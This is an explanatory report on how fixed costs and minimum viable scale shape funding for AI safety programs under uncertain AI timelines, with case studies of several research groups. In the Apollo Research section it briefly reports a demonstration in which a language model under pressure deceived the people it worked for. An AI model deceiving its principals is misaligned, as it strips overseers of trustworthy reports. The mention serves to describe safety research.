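# Fixed Costs, Minimum Viable Scale and Increasing Returns in AI Safety Research Programs

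## What are fixed costs and minimum viable scale, and why do they matter when AI timelines are uncertain?

AI safety research is work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Foundations, governments and AI companies mostly fund it through individual programs, such as an evaluation team, a theory institute or a fellowship that trains newcomers. Each program has to spend money before it produces useful results. Economists call costs that do not vary with output fixed costs, and the smallest budget or staff at which a program produces useful results is its minimum viable scale. Both matter to a funder who must divide a budget while unsure about AI timelines, that is, when AI will have transformative effects.

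Suppose a funder splits $10 million a year between two programs. One places engineers beside the teams that build today's most capable models, where they test safeguards. This work is useful only if transformative AI arrives within a few years and is built on roughly the present technology. The other trains doctoral students in the theory of how learning systems come to have goals, and needs about ten years to produce much. For simplicity, assume timelines are either short or long. The funder initially thought the two equally likely and gave each program $5 million, but new evidence has raised the probability of short timelines to 60%. Should the funder move $1 million from the doctoral program to the engineering program, or close the doctoral program entirely?

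### The basic terms

The answer depends on each program's impact function, which is the relation between the money, people and time put into the program and the good it does. Many activities have diminishing returns, meaning that each added unit of input achieves less than the one before. When someone waters tomatoes, the first can of water saves the plants, the second helps them grow, and the fifth runs off into the path. A lot of advice on charitable giving assumes that returns diminish from the first dollar, because donors can then follow a simple rule of giving the next dollar wherever it does the most good right now, then reassessing.

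Under that assumption, the funder can calculate the best split directly. Suppose each program's impact grows with the logarithm of its budget, a common rough guess for research. If the funder spends *x* million on the engineers and 10 − *x* on the students, and gives short timelines the probability *p*, it wants to maximize *p* ln(*x*) + (1 − *p*) ln(10 − *x*). At the best split, the last dollar does the same expected good in both programs, so *p*/*x* = (1 − *p*)/(10 − *x*), which gives *x* = 10*p*. Each program's share of the budget equals the probability of the scenario it serves, so a ten-point change in *p* moves $1 million. This is reweighting, which means moving part of a budget between programs as beliefs change while keeping every program open.

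Mistakes in estimating the probability also do little harm here. If the right probability is 55% and the funder acts on 60%, it loses about as much as it would from a 0.5% budget cut.

Under the logarithmic formula, closing a program is never the best choice, because the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as the program's funding approaches zero. Real programs don't work this way. Suppose the doctoral program needs at least $4.5 million to cover supervisors, stipends and rooms, and can't run without all three. That amount is its minimum viable scale, and the $4 million that the formula assigns to it would buy nothing. The funder can either give it $4.5 million or close it and give the engineers everything. If closing it is best, the result is a corner solution, which is a best allocation that gives at least one option nothing. Opening or closing a whole program when beliefs change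 is called a pivot. With some impact functions, the best choice switches from one arrangement to the other at a single probability.

A floor like that often comes from fixed costs, which stay the same however much a program produces. A bakery pays for its oven once and its rent every year, whether it bakes ten loaves or a thousand, while its flour bill grows with the number of loaves. Minimum viable scale can be well above the fixed cost, because the bakery must also pay wages before it can sell any bread.

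If the baker closes his shop, he stops paying rent and can sell the used oven, but he can't recover the money he spent on tiling and wiring. Past spending that closing can't recover is called a sunk cost, and he should ignore it when deciding whether to stay open. He should count next year's rent, because closing would avoid it. He may therefore be right to keep an existing shop even if he would never open a new one at today's bread prices. If he closes and prices recover, he has to pay for tiling and wiring again to reopen. A research program's restart costs include finding and training staff.

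### Three things that look alike

"It has to be big to work" can describe a fixed cost, true increasing returns or an indivisibility. People often confuse the three, but each leads to different decisions.

A weekend course might cost $10,000 for the hall and teacher, plus $500 per student for meals and materials. The average cost falls as the course grows, from $1,500 per student with ten students to $600 with a hundred. But each additional student still costs $500, so marginal returns never rise. Once somebody has paid for the hall and teacher, the funder only has to decide whether each additional place is worth $500. The first $10,000 teaches nobody, so a funder who only ever looked for the best use of the next dollar would never start the course.

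If returns diminish after the fixed cost *F* is paid, there is also a budget that gives the most impact per dollar. Suppose a program with a total budget of *x* has impact equal to the square root of its spending beyond *F*. Its impact per dollar is then √(*x* − *F*)/*x*, which peaks at *x* = 2*F*. With $2 million of fixed costs, a funder who is only just willing to support the program should give it about $4 million, and one who is slightly less willing should give it nothing. So a fixed cost can produce an all-or-nothing choice even when each dollar spent beyond it adds less impact than the one before.

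True increasing returns occur over a range where each added unit of input achieves more than the last. For example, if researchers each produce one unit of work a year alone, and each adds a tenth of a unit to every colleague's output by reading drafts and catching mistakes, a group of *n* people produces *n* + 0.1*n*(*n* − 1) units a year. The fifth person adds 1.8 units and the ninth adds 2.6. These gains cannot keep growing forever, because nobody reads a hundred colleagues' drafts and meetings take up time, so a realistic output curve steepens at first and flattens later. Whether AI safety groups are ever on the steepening part is an empirical question.

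An indivisible project produces nearly all of its value only when the last part of the money is spent. Half a bridge carries no traffic, and a second bridge next to the first adds little. Similarly, a medical trial with too few patients can leave its doctors unable to tell the drug's effect from chance, however well they run it.

If the budgets are halved, the course drops from 100 students on $60,000 to 40 on $30,000. The research group, cut from eight people to four, drops from 13.6 units of output to 5.2, or 38% of its earlier level. The bridge's output drops to zero. From outside, the course and the research group look nearly identical because each produces about two-fifths as much on half the money, which is probably why people confuse them. They differ in how much one more person would add at full size.

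A funder who hears that a program must be kept whole or closed should first find out whether the reason is fixed costs, a purchase that can't be divided, or the benefit of colleagues who improve each other's work, because the remedies differ. Two courses can share the fixed cost of a hall, and a small team can sit inside a university that already runs payroll and handles contracts. Several funders can split the price of an indivisible purchase such as a bridge, and some, such as large computers, can be rented by the hour. Colleagues who improve each other's work have no such substitute, though a team can find some of them in the office next door.

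Real funding thresholds are also less exact than $4.5 million. If the funder knows only that the threshold lies between $3.5 million and $5.5 million, each added dollar in that range raises the chance of reaching it, so expected impact rises gradually instead of jumping. Returns also depend on the timing of funding, because a program cannot expand its staff overnight. An unexpected mid-year grant therefore has quickly diminishing returns, whereas the same sum promised over three years lets the program hire.

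The problem is harder when a program has more than one funder. Suppose two foundations each give the doctoral program $2.5 million, and each trims its grant by $300,000 after reading the same news about AI. Each meant only to reweight its portfolio, but together they have left the program with $4.4 million, which is too little to keep it open.

### How far apart the 2026 forecasts are

Being somewhat wrong about AI timelines does little harm when returns diminish from the first dollar, but it can mean losing a whole program when that program has a minimum viable scale. It therefore matters how settled beliefs about timelines are.

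AI timelines are not settled. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, is near the early end. In the November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers with no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a survey in April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of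 the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by the end of 2039. The median year for superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, was 2047.

Some of this gap comes from the definitions, but most of it looks like real disagreement. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to master one line of work, while the Institute's AGI has to master all non-physical work at a low enough cost and then persuade a panel. The AI Futures Project also forecasts what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which the Institute's question did not assume. But Top-Expert-Dominating AI requires at least as much skill as the Institute's AGI, and its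 forecasts are still much earlier. Crudely multiplying the Institute's medians gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, compared with a 35 to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

The forecasts also move quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, both in one quarter. An Automated Coder exists when a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August the AI Futures Project reported only slightly shorter timelines. The jump to 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher came three months later. Until then Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given that system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

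Forecasters don't always move in the same direction. Among those tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026*, only one moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. A funder who had closed a program because of the 2025 trend might have wanted it back within about a year.

The November jump is based mostly on an 11-week study of research at the AI company Anthropic, conducted by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lifland and colleagues took this to imply that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier,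 even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speedup by November below 4%. A surprise that large is a good reason to update, but also to wonder what else the model gets wrong. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that outsiders can't check much of the evidence because Anthropic redacted the most important parts.

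Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects the fast forecasts on other grounds. He argues that benchmarks favor tidy tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter pieces of real work than the forecasts imply, and that this gap is growing. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so his evidence and METR's barely overlap.

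Forecasters' track records, however, are a reason to discount the Institute's later dates somewhat. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. These results are weaker evidence about 2050 than about next year.

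For the funder with $10 million, a ten-point change of mind is small compared with the disagreement between forecasts. Under the proportional rule, the engineers would get at least $3.5 million to $6.5 million based on the AI Futures Project's range for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, but less than $2 million based on the Institute's figures. At the upper end of the first range, the doctoral program gets $3.5 million, which is $1 million below its floor. With the Institute's figures, the engineers may be unable to operate instead. The funder's choice of forecast then determines which program exists. This is a problem for anyone who plans around a single date, and it is one reason the philosopher Toby Ord argues for broad timelines.

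Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Given that uncertainty, he argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it stakes everything on 2027 with no fallback in case no such AI arrives that year. A funder that can reweight its spending across timelines avoids both mistakes almost automatically, but one whose programs have a minimum viable scale has to fund the fallback deliberately.

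## When does the best split of a budget jump instead of shifting smoothly?

The best split jumps when fixed costs are large relative to the budget. We can work out how large those costs have to be using the example of the funder with $10 million and two programs.

The engineering program, S, is useful only if timelines are short, and the doctoral program, L, only if they are long. Short timelines have probability *p* and long ones 1 − *p*. For simplicity, both programs have the same fixed cost *F* and the same returns beyond it. If its scenario comes about, a program with a total budget of *x* million dollars achieves ln(1 + *x* − *F*) when *x* is at least *F*, and nothing when *x* is below *F*. Because of the 1 inside the logarithm, a program whose budget equals *F* achieves zero.

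### Two programs and one budget

With no fixed cost, the funder chooses S's budget *x* to maximize *p* ln(1 + *x*) + (1 − *p*) ln(11 − *x*). Setting the value of the last dollar equal in both programs, as before, gives *x* = 12*p* − 1. S gets $5 million at even odds and $6.2 million at 60%. L's budget shrinks smoothly to zero as *p* rises to 11/12, so there is no jump when L closes.

If each program now has a fixed cost of $4 million, opening both uses up $8 million before either achieves anything. At even odds, the funder has $1 million left for each, and the expected impact is ln 2, or 0.69. If it opens only one, that program has $6 million beyond its fixed cost, and the expected impact is 0.5 × ln 7, or 0.97. Uneven odds strengthen the case for a single program. When the scenario that favors S has a 60% probability, opening both programs has an expected impact of 0.71, compared with 1.17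 for S alone. So the funder should give everything to the program suited to the likelier scenario, and the whole $10 million moves from one program to the other when *p* crosses 0.5.

If the budget doubles to $20 million and each program's fixed cost stays at $4 million, a funder who opens both programs has $12 million to spend beyond the fixed costs. S's best total budget is then 3 + 14*p* million dollars. The two programs together are worth ln 14 + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), while S alone is worth *p* ln 17, so keeping both open is better when *p* is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Within that range, the funder moves $1.4 million between the programs for each 0.1 change in *p*. When *p* rises past about 0.72, L's budget drops from about $6.9 million to zero. L could operate on $5 million, but the funder should never give it that amount, because S would do more good with the same money.

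Best budgets for S and L, in millions of dollars:

| Total budget | Fixed cost of each program | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 and 5 | 6.2 and 3.8 | 8.6 and 1.4 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 and 0, or 0 and 10 | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 |
| 20 | 4 | 10 and 10 | 11.4 and 8.6 | 20 and 0 |

The same $4 million program is therefore all-or-nothing for one funder and adjustable, within limits, for another with twice the money. For a total budget *B*, two programs beat one at even odds when (1 + *B*/2 − *F*)² is greater than 1 + *B* − *F*. The cutoff is a fixed cost of $3.2 million for a $10 million budget and $7.3 million for a $20 million budget. If impact grows with the square root of spending beyond the fixed cost, the cutoff is exactly a third of the budget at any size. So a funder choosing between two similar programs should start to consider funding only one when each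 program's fixed cost is roughly a third of the budget.

A larger budget makes the jump a smaller share of the total but doesn't remove it. With $100 million and the same $4 million fixed cost, L stays open until *p* reaches about 0.95, when its funding drops from $7.8 million to zero. That drop is 8% of the budget, compared with 34% for the funder with $20 million.

### Why the next-dollar rule fails

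The rule of giving the next dollar wherever it does the most good works when every impact function is concave, meaning that returns always diminish. A stretch of increasing returns is convex, and a fixed cost has a similar effect because the curve stays at zero before it rises. The rule would never start the weekend course, and it would never open S or L either, even though $10 million in one of them does a lot of good.

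The rule also fails once programs are running. Suppose a funder splits $10 million equally between L and S. At even odds, moving all $5 million from L to S raises expected impact by 40%, even though any small change to the split slightly lowers it. The equal split therefore looks best unless the funder compares whole portfolios.

"Neglectedness" has the same weakness. People who try to give effectively often rank problems by how big they are, how easily money makes progress on them, and how little others have already spent. The third criterion, neglectedness, follows from assuming logarithmic returns. If the good done is scale × tractability × ln(total spending), the value of the next dollar is scale × tractability ÷ total spending, so a problem with half as much money offers twice as much per extra dollar. This rule fails for a program with a $4 million fixed cost. At $1 million the program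 is very neglected, but another dollar achieves nothing. The next dollar is worth most just after the program passes $4 million, and by $10 million it is worth a seventh as much. Neglectedness is a good guide from $4 million upward, but below that a program can have so little funding that a small grant achieves nothing.

Fixed costs also make mistakes about *p* more harmful. Suppose the right probability is 40% and the funder acts on 55%. With $10 million and no fixed costs, it loses 2.5% of the impact it could have had. With fixed costs of $4 million, it opens the wrong program and loses a third. Acting on 51% when the truth is 49% loses 4% of the impact with the fixed costs and less than 0.1% without them. In the smooth case the loss grows with the square of the error, whereas in the all-or-nothing case it depends only on which side of the threshold the funder's estimate falls. If the truth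 is 40%, a funder who believes 51% therefore loses as much as one who believes 95%.

At the threshold the two choices are equally good, and close to it they are nearly so, which means a funder there doesn't face an emergency. In this model, a wrong pivot loses a lot of value only when the funder's true position is well on the other side of the threshold. But the model leaves out the cost of reopening a program, which would make repeated small mistakes expensive too.

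A funder can judge each project at full scale instead of by the effect of the next dollar. The funder estimates how much of a problem the project could solve in a reasonably good case, how much money it needs for a real chance of doing so, and how likely it is to succeed with that money. Size of problem × share solved × chance of success ÷ total cost gives an average impact per dollar. The funder then pays in full for the best project it can afford and repeats with what is left. Startup investors think in much the same way. The method suits budgets several times larger than the cost of a typical project, and projects that don't depend much on each other.

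It works in the example when money is tight. With a $4 million fixed cost, impact per dollar peaks at a budget of about $8 million. A funder with $10 million who believes short timelines are more likely pays for S in full. The remaining $2 million can't open L, so the funder adds it to S, and putting all $10 million into S is the best choice.

With $20 million, the method can produce the wrong split. At *p* = 0.8 the funder would give $8 million to S, then $8 million to L, then the remaining $4 million to S, and would achieve 8% less than it could. The method leaves out the option of expanding a project that is already running. To correct this, the funder can also compare what $8 million would achieve in L with what it would add to S. The money is worth 0.32 in L and 0.51 in S, on top of the $12 million S already has. With this check, the funder closes L at almost exactly the right probability.

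No shortcut works for impact functions of every shape, but a funder with ten programs can list all 1,024 combinations of open and closed programs in a spreadsheet. If returns diminish beyond the fixed costs, the next-dollar rule gives the best split among the open programs in each combination.

### When a little information is worth nothing

A funder close to a threshold may want better evidence about timelines before it moves several million dollars. Suppose a study is equally likely to raise or lower the $20 million funder's *p* by 0.05. At *p* = 0.8, the study is worth nothing because L stays closed whether *p* moves to 0.75 or 0.85. At *p* = 0.5, it lets the funder adjust the split slightly, which does as much good as $70,000 of extra budget. Near *p* = 0.72, where L is about to close, the study is worth about $700,000.

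De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove that this pattern is general. In their example, an insurer charges a fixed fee plus a rate for each unit of cover. A buyer who thinks a loss is unlikely buys nothing. At a threshold probability of loss, her best choice jumps from no cover to a substantial amount, and above the threshold the best amount rises smoothly. Suppose she can learn something that shifts her estimate by a small amount ε in either direction. This information is worth nothing below the threshold. Its value is proportional to ε at the threshold and to ε² above it, because a slightly wrong amount of cover is nearly as good as the right one.

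A 1984 theorem by the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz connects this to increasing returns. It gives conditions under which the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. If larger amounts are worth something, the marginal value must then rise over some range. Chade and Schlee (2001) set out the conditions in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*. There are finitely many states of the world and possible signals, and the probability of each signal in each state changes smoothly as the amount of information, θ, rises from zero. There must also be a best decision that is the same for every signal when θ is zero and changes continuously as θ rises from zero.

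The proof starts from the case of no information, where the decision-maker takes the same action *a* whatever signal appears. A little information makes some signals more likely and others less likely, depending on the state. But every signal still leads to an action very close to *a*, and the probabilities in each state still add up to one, so the gains and losses cancel to a first approximation.

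If the theorem applies, nobody buys information in small amounts. Chade and Schlee list some consequences, including that demand changes abruptly with price and that people tend to specialize in producing information. Keppo, Moscarini and Smith (2005), in *The Demand for Information*, calculate the smallest sensible purchase. In their model, which has two states of the world and a continuous stream of noisy data, that purchase costs on average more than 2.5% of what is at stake, or more than $250,000 for a $10 million decision. Demand is highest when the decision-maker is most uncertain.

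This matters for AI safety because much of the research does good by informing decisions. Suppose a company will release a model unless the evidence of danger is strong. Three small studies that each raise the company's concern a little may not change its decision. The research would then have increasing returns even with no fixed costs, because of how the company uses the results.

Chade and Schlee call their own versions of the conditions strong, and their counterexamples show where the conditions fail. In one, the decision-maker starts out indifferent between actions, so any news breaks the tie and even the first bit of information has value. In another, a small amount of information means a small chance of learning the truth for certain. Its value is proportional to that chance from the start, since a 1% chance of certainty is worth 1% as much as certainty.

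How the quantity of information is measured also matters. If θ is the length of time someone watches a noisy process, beliefs typically move by an amount proportional to the square root of θ. De Lara and Gossner show that the marginal value of the first moments of watching is then infinite for someone who is undecided, positive for someone who adjusts smoothly, and zero for someone whose choice small changes of belief would not alter. De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, found a condition on the information alone that makes its marginal value zero for every decision-maker.

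Chade and Schlee prove that changing how the quantity of information is measured can't remove this nonconcavity if information starts with zero marginal value and a positive marginal cost. They conclude that increasing returns are hard to rule out in a general model, though the exact Radner–Stiglitz form needs special conditions. They also note that economists know very little about which formula for producing information is realistic, and whether returns increase can depend on the formula.

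Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues for measuring information by how far it can be expected to move beliefs, for example by the expected fall in uncertainty. If the decision-maker gets the most useful evidence of a given amount, the value of information rises from the first unit and never has increasing returns, because half the amount can take the form of a 50% chance of a full study. If the decision-maker gets the least useful evidence of that amount instead, small quantities are almost always worthless.

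In practice, the answer depends on whether a small budget can buy a small chance of decisive evidence or only a sure supply of weak evidence. A team that searches a model for signs of deception may find nothing for a year and then find something that changes a company's plans. A team half the size might have about half the chance of such a finding. A survey that always moves opinion by a percentage point or two has no chance of a decisive result. METR's study of Anthropic, which led the AI Futures Project to move a forecast to 2027, was closer to the search for deception, but a study a tenth the size could be expected to have a tenth of the effect only if it still had some chance of the same surprise. This is all theory, and none of these authors tested it on research programs.

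### What softens the jump

The two-program example assumes that the funder knows the fixed cost exactly, has only two programs to choose from, and acts alone. Relaxing these assumptions matters, though uncertainty about the fixed cost matters less than one might expect.

The best split often still jumps when the funder doesn't know where the threshold lies, even though that uncertainty makes the impact function smooth. Suppose the fixed cost could be anything from $2 million to $6 million, all equally likely, and the funder has to commit its $10 million before finding out. At even odds, two programs are worth 0.64 and one is worth 0.97, nearly the same as when the cost was known to be $4 million. The impact function still gets steeper over the range that matters, because each added dollar raises the chance of passing the threshold and helps more if the program has already passed it.

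Uncertainty about the fixed cost makes the choice less all-or-nothing when a small budget has a real chance of working. If there is a 50% chance that the programs have no fixed cost, perhaps because a university can house them for free, and a 50% chance that the fixed cost is $4 million, splitting the money equally is worth 1.24, compared with 1.09 for backing one program. As *p* rises further, L's budget still changes unevenly, but it reaches zero gradually at about *p* = 0.81. A funder who is unsure of the minimum should ask whether the program might work on very little money. If nobody thinks it might, uncertainty about the exact figure doesn't justify a small grant.

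The best split shifts more smoothly when the budget is spread over many small programs. Suppose twenty programs that each cost $500,000 replace S and L, ten for each scenario, and the total good done on each side follows the logarithmic formula without a large fixed cost. When *p* rises from 50% to 60%, the funder does best to close two long-timeline programs and open two short-timeline ones. The budget can move in steps of 5%, although each closure is still all-or-nothing for the people who work there.

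This works only if the programs are separate. Ten theory groups that hire from the same doctoral program share its fixed cost, whoever pays it. Closing two groups may do little harm, but closing six could leave the doctoral program with too few jobs for its graduates. A funder that counts grants may then believe the best split of its budget shifts smoothly, when the ten groups are in effect one large program.

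### Several funders and small donors

Two funders with $10 million each have $20 million between them, which is enough to keep both programs open at *p* = 0.6. If they act separately on the same forecast, each would put everything into S, for a total expected impact of 1.70. If one funds S and the other funds L, the total is 1.95, within about 1% of the best a single funder with $20 million could do. A community of funders can therefore stay diversified even when each one funds a single program.

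The two funders don't need to merge or agree on a joint plan, as long as the second knows what the first has done. If the first has already put $10 million into S, the second's best choice at 60% is L, because opening L raises total impact by 0.78 and adding to S would raise it by 0.53. The problem arises when both read the same news in the same week and announce their decisions a month later, so that each decides without knowing the other's choice. A funder considering a pivot should therefore find out what the others are about to do before asking what it would do as the only funder.

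Funders who disagree about timelines may divide the work without meaning to. If one puts the probability of short timelines at 70% and another puts it at 30%, they will choose different programs. This helps only while they disagree, and the same unexpected news can lead both to choose the same program.

Coordination is harder when no funder can pay for a whole program. If ten donors each have a tenth of the cost, each one's gift is worth making only if the other nine give as well. They may all be happy with any of several projects and still fail to choose the same one. Donors can solve this with conditional pledges, placing their money with a third party that releases it if the total reaches the target and returns it if not. Crowdfunding sites use the same arrangement for products that can't be made in part. For a research program, the target should cover enough years to make hiring possible,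 since a total that only just covers this year's fixed cost buys very little.

A donor lottery is another way to reach scale. Donors pay into a pool, and one donor, drawn at random with a probability proportional to their contribution, decides where the whole pool goes. Someone who contributes $1,000 might get a 1% chance of directing $100,000. On average, each donor directs as much money as before, but the winner has enough to justify weeks of research or to start a project with a minimum size, and the other donors don't have to do the research. This is close to Whitmeyer's point about information, since a chance of a large budget can be worth more than a guaranteed small one.

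The two-program example shows when betting the budget stops helping. A funder with $4 million can only cover S's fixed cost, so it achieves nothing. If it stakes the money on a fair coin toss for $8 million, it has a 50% chance of achieving ln 5, for an expected value of 0.80 if S's scenario comes about. For a funder with $10 million, a toss for $20 million would be a mistake, because S achieves 1.95 without the bet and an average of only 1.42 with it. For similar reasons, a small charity with a budget of $50,000 would usually prefer a certain $10,000 to a 10% chance of $100,000.

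Donors tried this in January 2017, when eighteen people put about $46,000 into the first donor lottery. The researcher Paul Christiano backed it with his donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends grants to charities. Tim Telleen-Lawton, who had put in $5,050, won the right to direct the pool, with the option of a second bet to reach $100,000. Another lottery in January 2023 had a prize of $2 million.

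*Donor lotteries aren't worth the effort* argues that the benefits are small in practice. The idea is hard to explain, so it mostly attracts people who already think carefully about giving, and the sums have been modest. It recommends EA Funds instead, where many donors give to a common pool and evaluators choose the grants. The funds offer the same economies of scale in a form that ordinary donors understand. The $2 million prize slightly weakens the point about modest sums, though a backer can offer a prize much larger than the entrants' total contributions.

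In the timelines problem, a common pool has another advantage over a lottery because it can be large enough to keep both S and L open, whereas a lottery winner with $10 million would back only one. But the pool's managers then act on a single estimate of *p*, and if that estimate is badly wrong, there may be no other funder of similar size to fund the program they close.

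## What does an AI safety program have to pay before it produces results?

A fixed cost of about a third of the budget can force an all-or-nothing choice. AI safety groups have started on very different amounts. A theory team of four began with $145,000, while a team of eight that tests models needed more than $1.4 million for its first year. The groups had or asked for these sums, and might have managed on less.

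Such sums are small for the largest funder. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave more than $205 million to groups working on transformative AI in roughly two years from January 2024. The foundation could open or close either team by moving one or two percent of a year's grants. A donor with $4 million a year who wanted to pay for the eight testers alone would be in much the same position as the funder choosing between S and L.

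### Research organizations

Apollo Research, a London group that tests whether AI models deceive people, launched at the end of May 2023 with eight people and some initial funding, and asked for another $1.4 million to cover its first year. Its first prominent result came about five months later, when it built a demonstration for the UK government's AI Safety Summit in which a language model under pressure deceived the people it was working for (Apollo Research, 2024).

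Few new groups can count on starting as quickly as Apollo Research did. Many of its founders had worked together before, and they already agreed on what to study. The group grew from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months, and new hires were typically ready to work on its main projects within a week or two. It credits processes that it set up before it grew, so it did part of the work of expanding in advance.

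Timaeus, which started in October 2023, took longer. It studies how models learn, using singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that relates what a model has learned to the geometry of its errors. Its researchers spent the first year or so checking the theory's predictions on small models and getting its methods to work on models with billions of parameters. They were able to start applying the work directly to safety only around the start of 2025, and hoped to show concrete improvements within another 6 to 12 months. Timaeus therefore needed about a year to produce a useful result if a confirmed prediction counts, or about two years if only a safety improvement does, assuming the plan held.

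Start-up time reduces the value of a program's results. In a model of field-building programs commissioned by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, so a two-year delay removes 36% and a five-month delay removes 9%. The modelers chose 20% because people who enter a young field early have more influence on it, but they accept that someone who expects better tools later might prefer later research. A funder who expects transformative AI soon should use a much higher rate, since a result that arrives after it may be worth nothing.

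An established evaluator costs several times as much as either start-up. METR, the nonprofit whose study of Anthropic moved the forecasts, spent $8.2 million in 2024, about half of it on salaries, according to tax data on ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The rest probably went mostly on benefits, contractors, computing and offices. METR ended the year with $5.4 million in net assets, enough for about eight months at that rate. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) gives a rule of always holding at least six months' money. Funders of such a group therefore have to provide at least half a year's costs beyond what it will spend, although that money can go to other work if the group closes.

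A fixed cost should make the average cost per person fall as a team grows, but Timaeus's funding per person rose. It started with $145,000 for four people, or about $36,000 each. For 2025 it had about $2.5 million for eight people, or $313,000 each, which would fall to $208,000 each if it grew to the planned twelve. Even if the first $145,000 covered only six months, annual funding per person still rose several times over.

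A straight line through the two budgets implies a fixed cost of minus $2.2 million, which is impossible. The likely explanation is that Timaeus became a different kind of program. Its founders probably accepted low pay and worked on small models, while the later team needed engineers and much more computing. The figures also measure money raised, which may differ from money spent. The fall from $313,000 to $208,000 per person comes only from dividing the same sum among more people. Timaeus does show that a few theorists can start a program with very little money, and that the initial budget can be a poor guide to what the program will cost later.

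### The technical base

Before an evaluator can test a model, it needs tasks of known difficulty, software to run them, computers, secure systems and permission to use the model. METR judges a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, which requires paying skilled people to do the tasks.

That bill grows with the length of the tasks. The technical staff named in METR's tax filing typically earn around $200,000 a year, or about $100 an hour. At that rate, timing three experts on each of a hundred one-hour tasks would cost about $30,000, and it would cost about $1.2 million if each task took a 40-hour week. One benchmark that METR built with the research group Epoch AI already tests whether AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, can recreate programs that would take people weeks. The fixed cost of measuring the best models therefore rises as the models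 improve, and older tasks stop being informative once every new model can do them.

Once someone has timed a task or written the software, others can reuse it at little cost. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the release of Hawk, its platform for running large-scale evaluations, which at least one government unit can now use. If METR closed, its timed tasks and Hawk would still lower the next evaluator's start-up costs.

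Programs can often buy computing in small amounts. Timaeus's main measurement takes more memory than training the model does, but a few hundred samples are often enough even for large models, so a team can rent big machines for a short time. Some funders pay for computing separately. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a $600,000 computing grant from Coefficient Giving in July 2026, followed by $22.7 million of general support in October.

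Access to unreleased models is harder to obtain, because no one sells it. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies use them. One METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents. By then METR had been independent for more than two years, and a new evaluator with the same budget would be unlikely to get such access in its first year.

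Deep access also takes a lot of staff time. In November 2026 Apollo Research described a pilot in which six of its evaluators spent four months, or two person-years in total, looking at OpenAI's training, testing and internal use of models. A group with three evaluators could hardly do that while also testing anyone else's models.

### Talent programs

MATS trains newcomers to AI safety by pairing them with experienced researchers. It spent $2.9 million in 2024, its first year as an independent charity, according to Siviq, a website that republishes tax data. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists gifts totaling $6.2 million in 2024 and $20.9 million in 2025.

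MATS has many donors, but about 96% of its 2025 funding came from Coefficient Giving and its closest partner foundation, Good Ventures. Whether MATS reaches its minimum viable scale therefore depends on one set of grantmakers and their view of AI timelines.

MATS's costs resemble those of the weekend course. It needs permanent staff, a way to choose applicants and a network of mentors before the first fellow arrives, and each fellow then adds a fairly constant amount to the total. For its autumn 2026 program, MATS offers each fellow $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. Over three months, the stipend and computing alone come to $39,000 per fellow. MATS has also moved to three fellowships a year, which spreads the year-round costs over more people, but it must find enough mentors for each round.

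The benefits can take years to appear. MATS began in 2021, and Apollo launched in 2023. In a testimonial in MATS's call for applicants, Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive and a former MATS fellow, says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the program. Founders' testimonials in an advertisement are weak evidence about the average fellow. But if one new organization for every fifty places is typical, most of a talent program's value comes from rare successes, and a small cohort could easily produce none.

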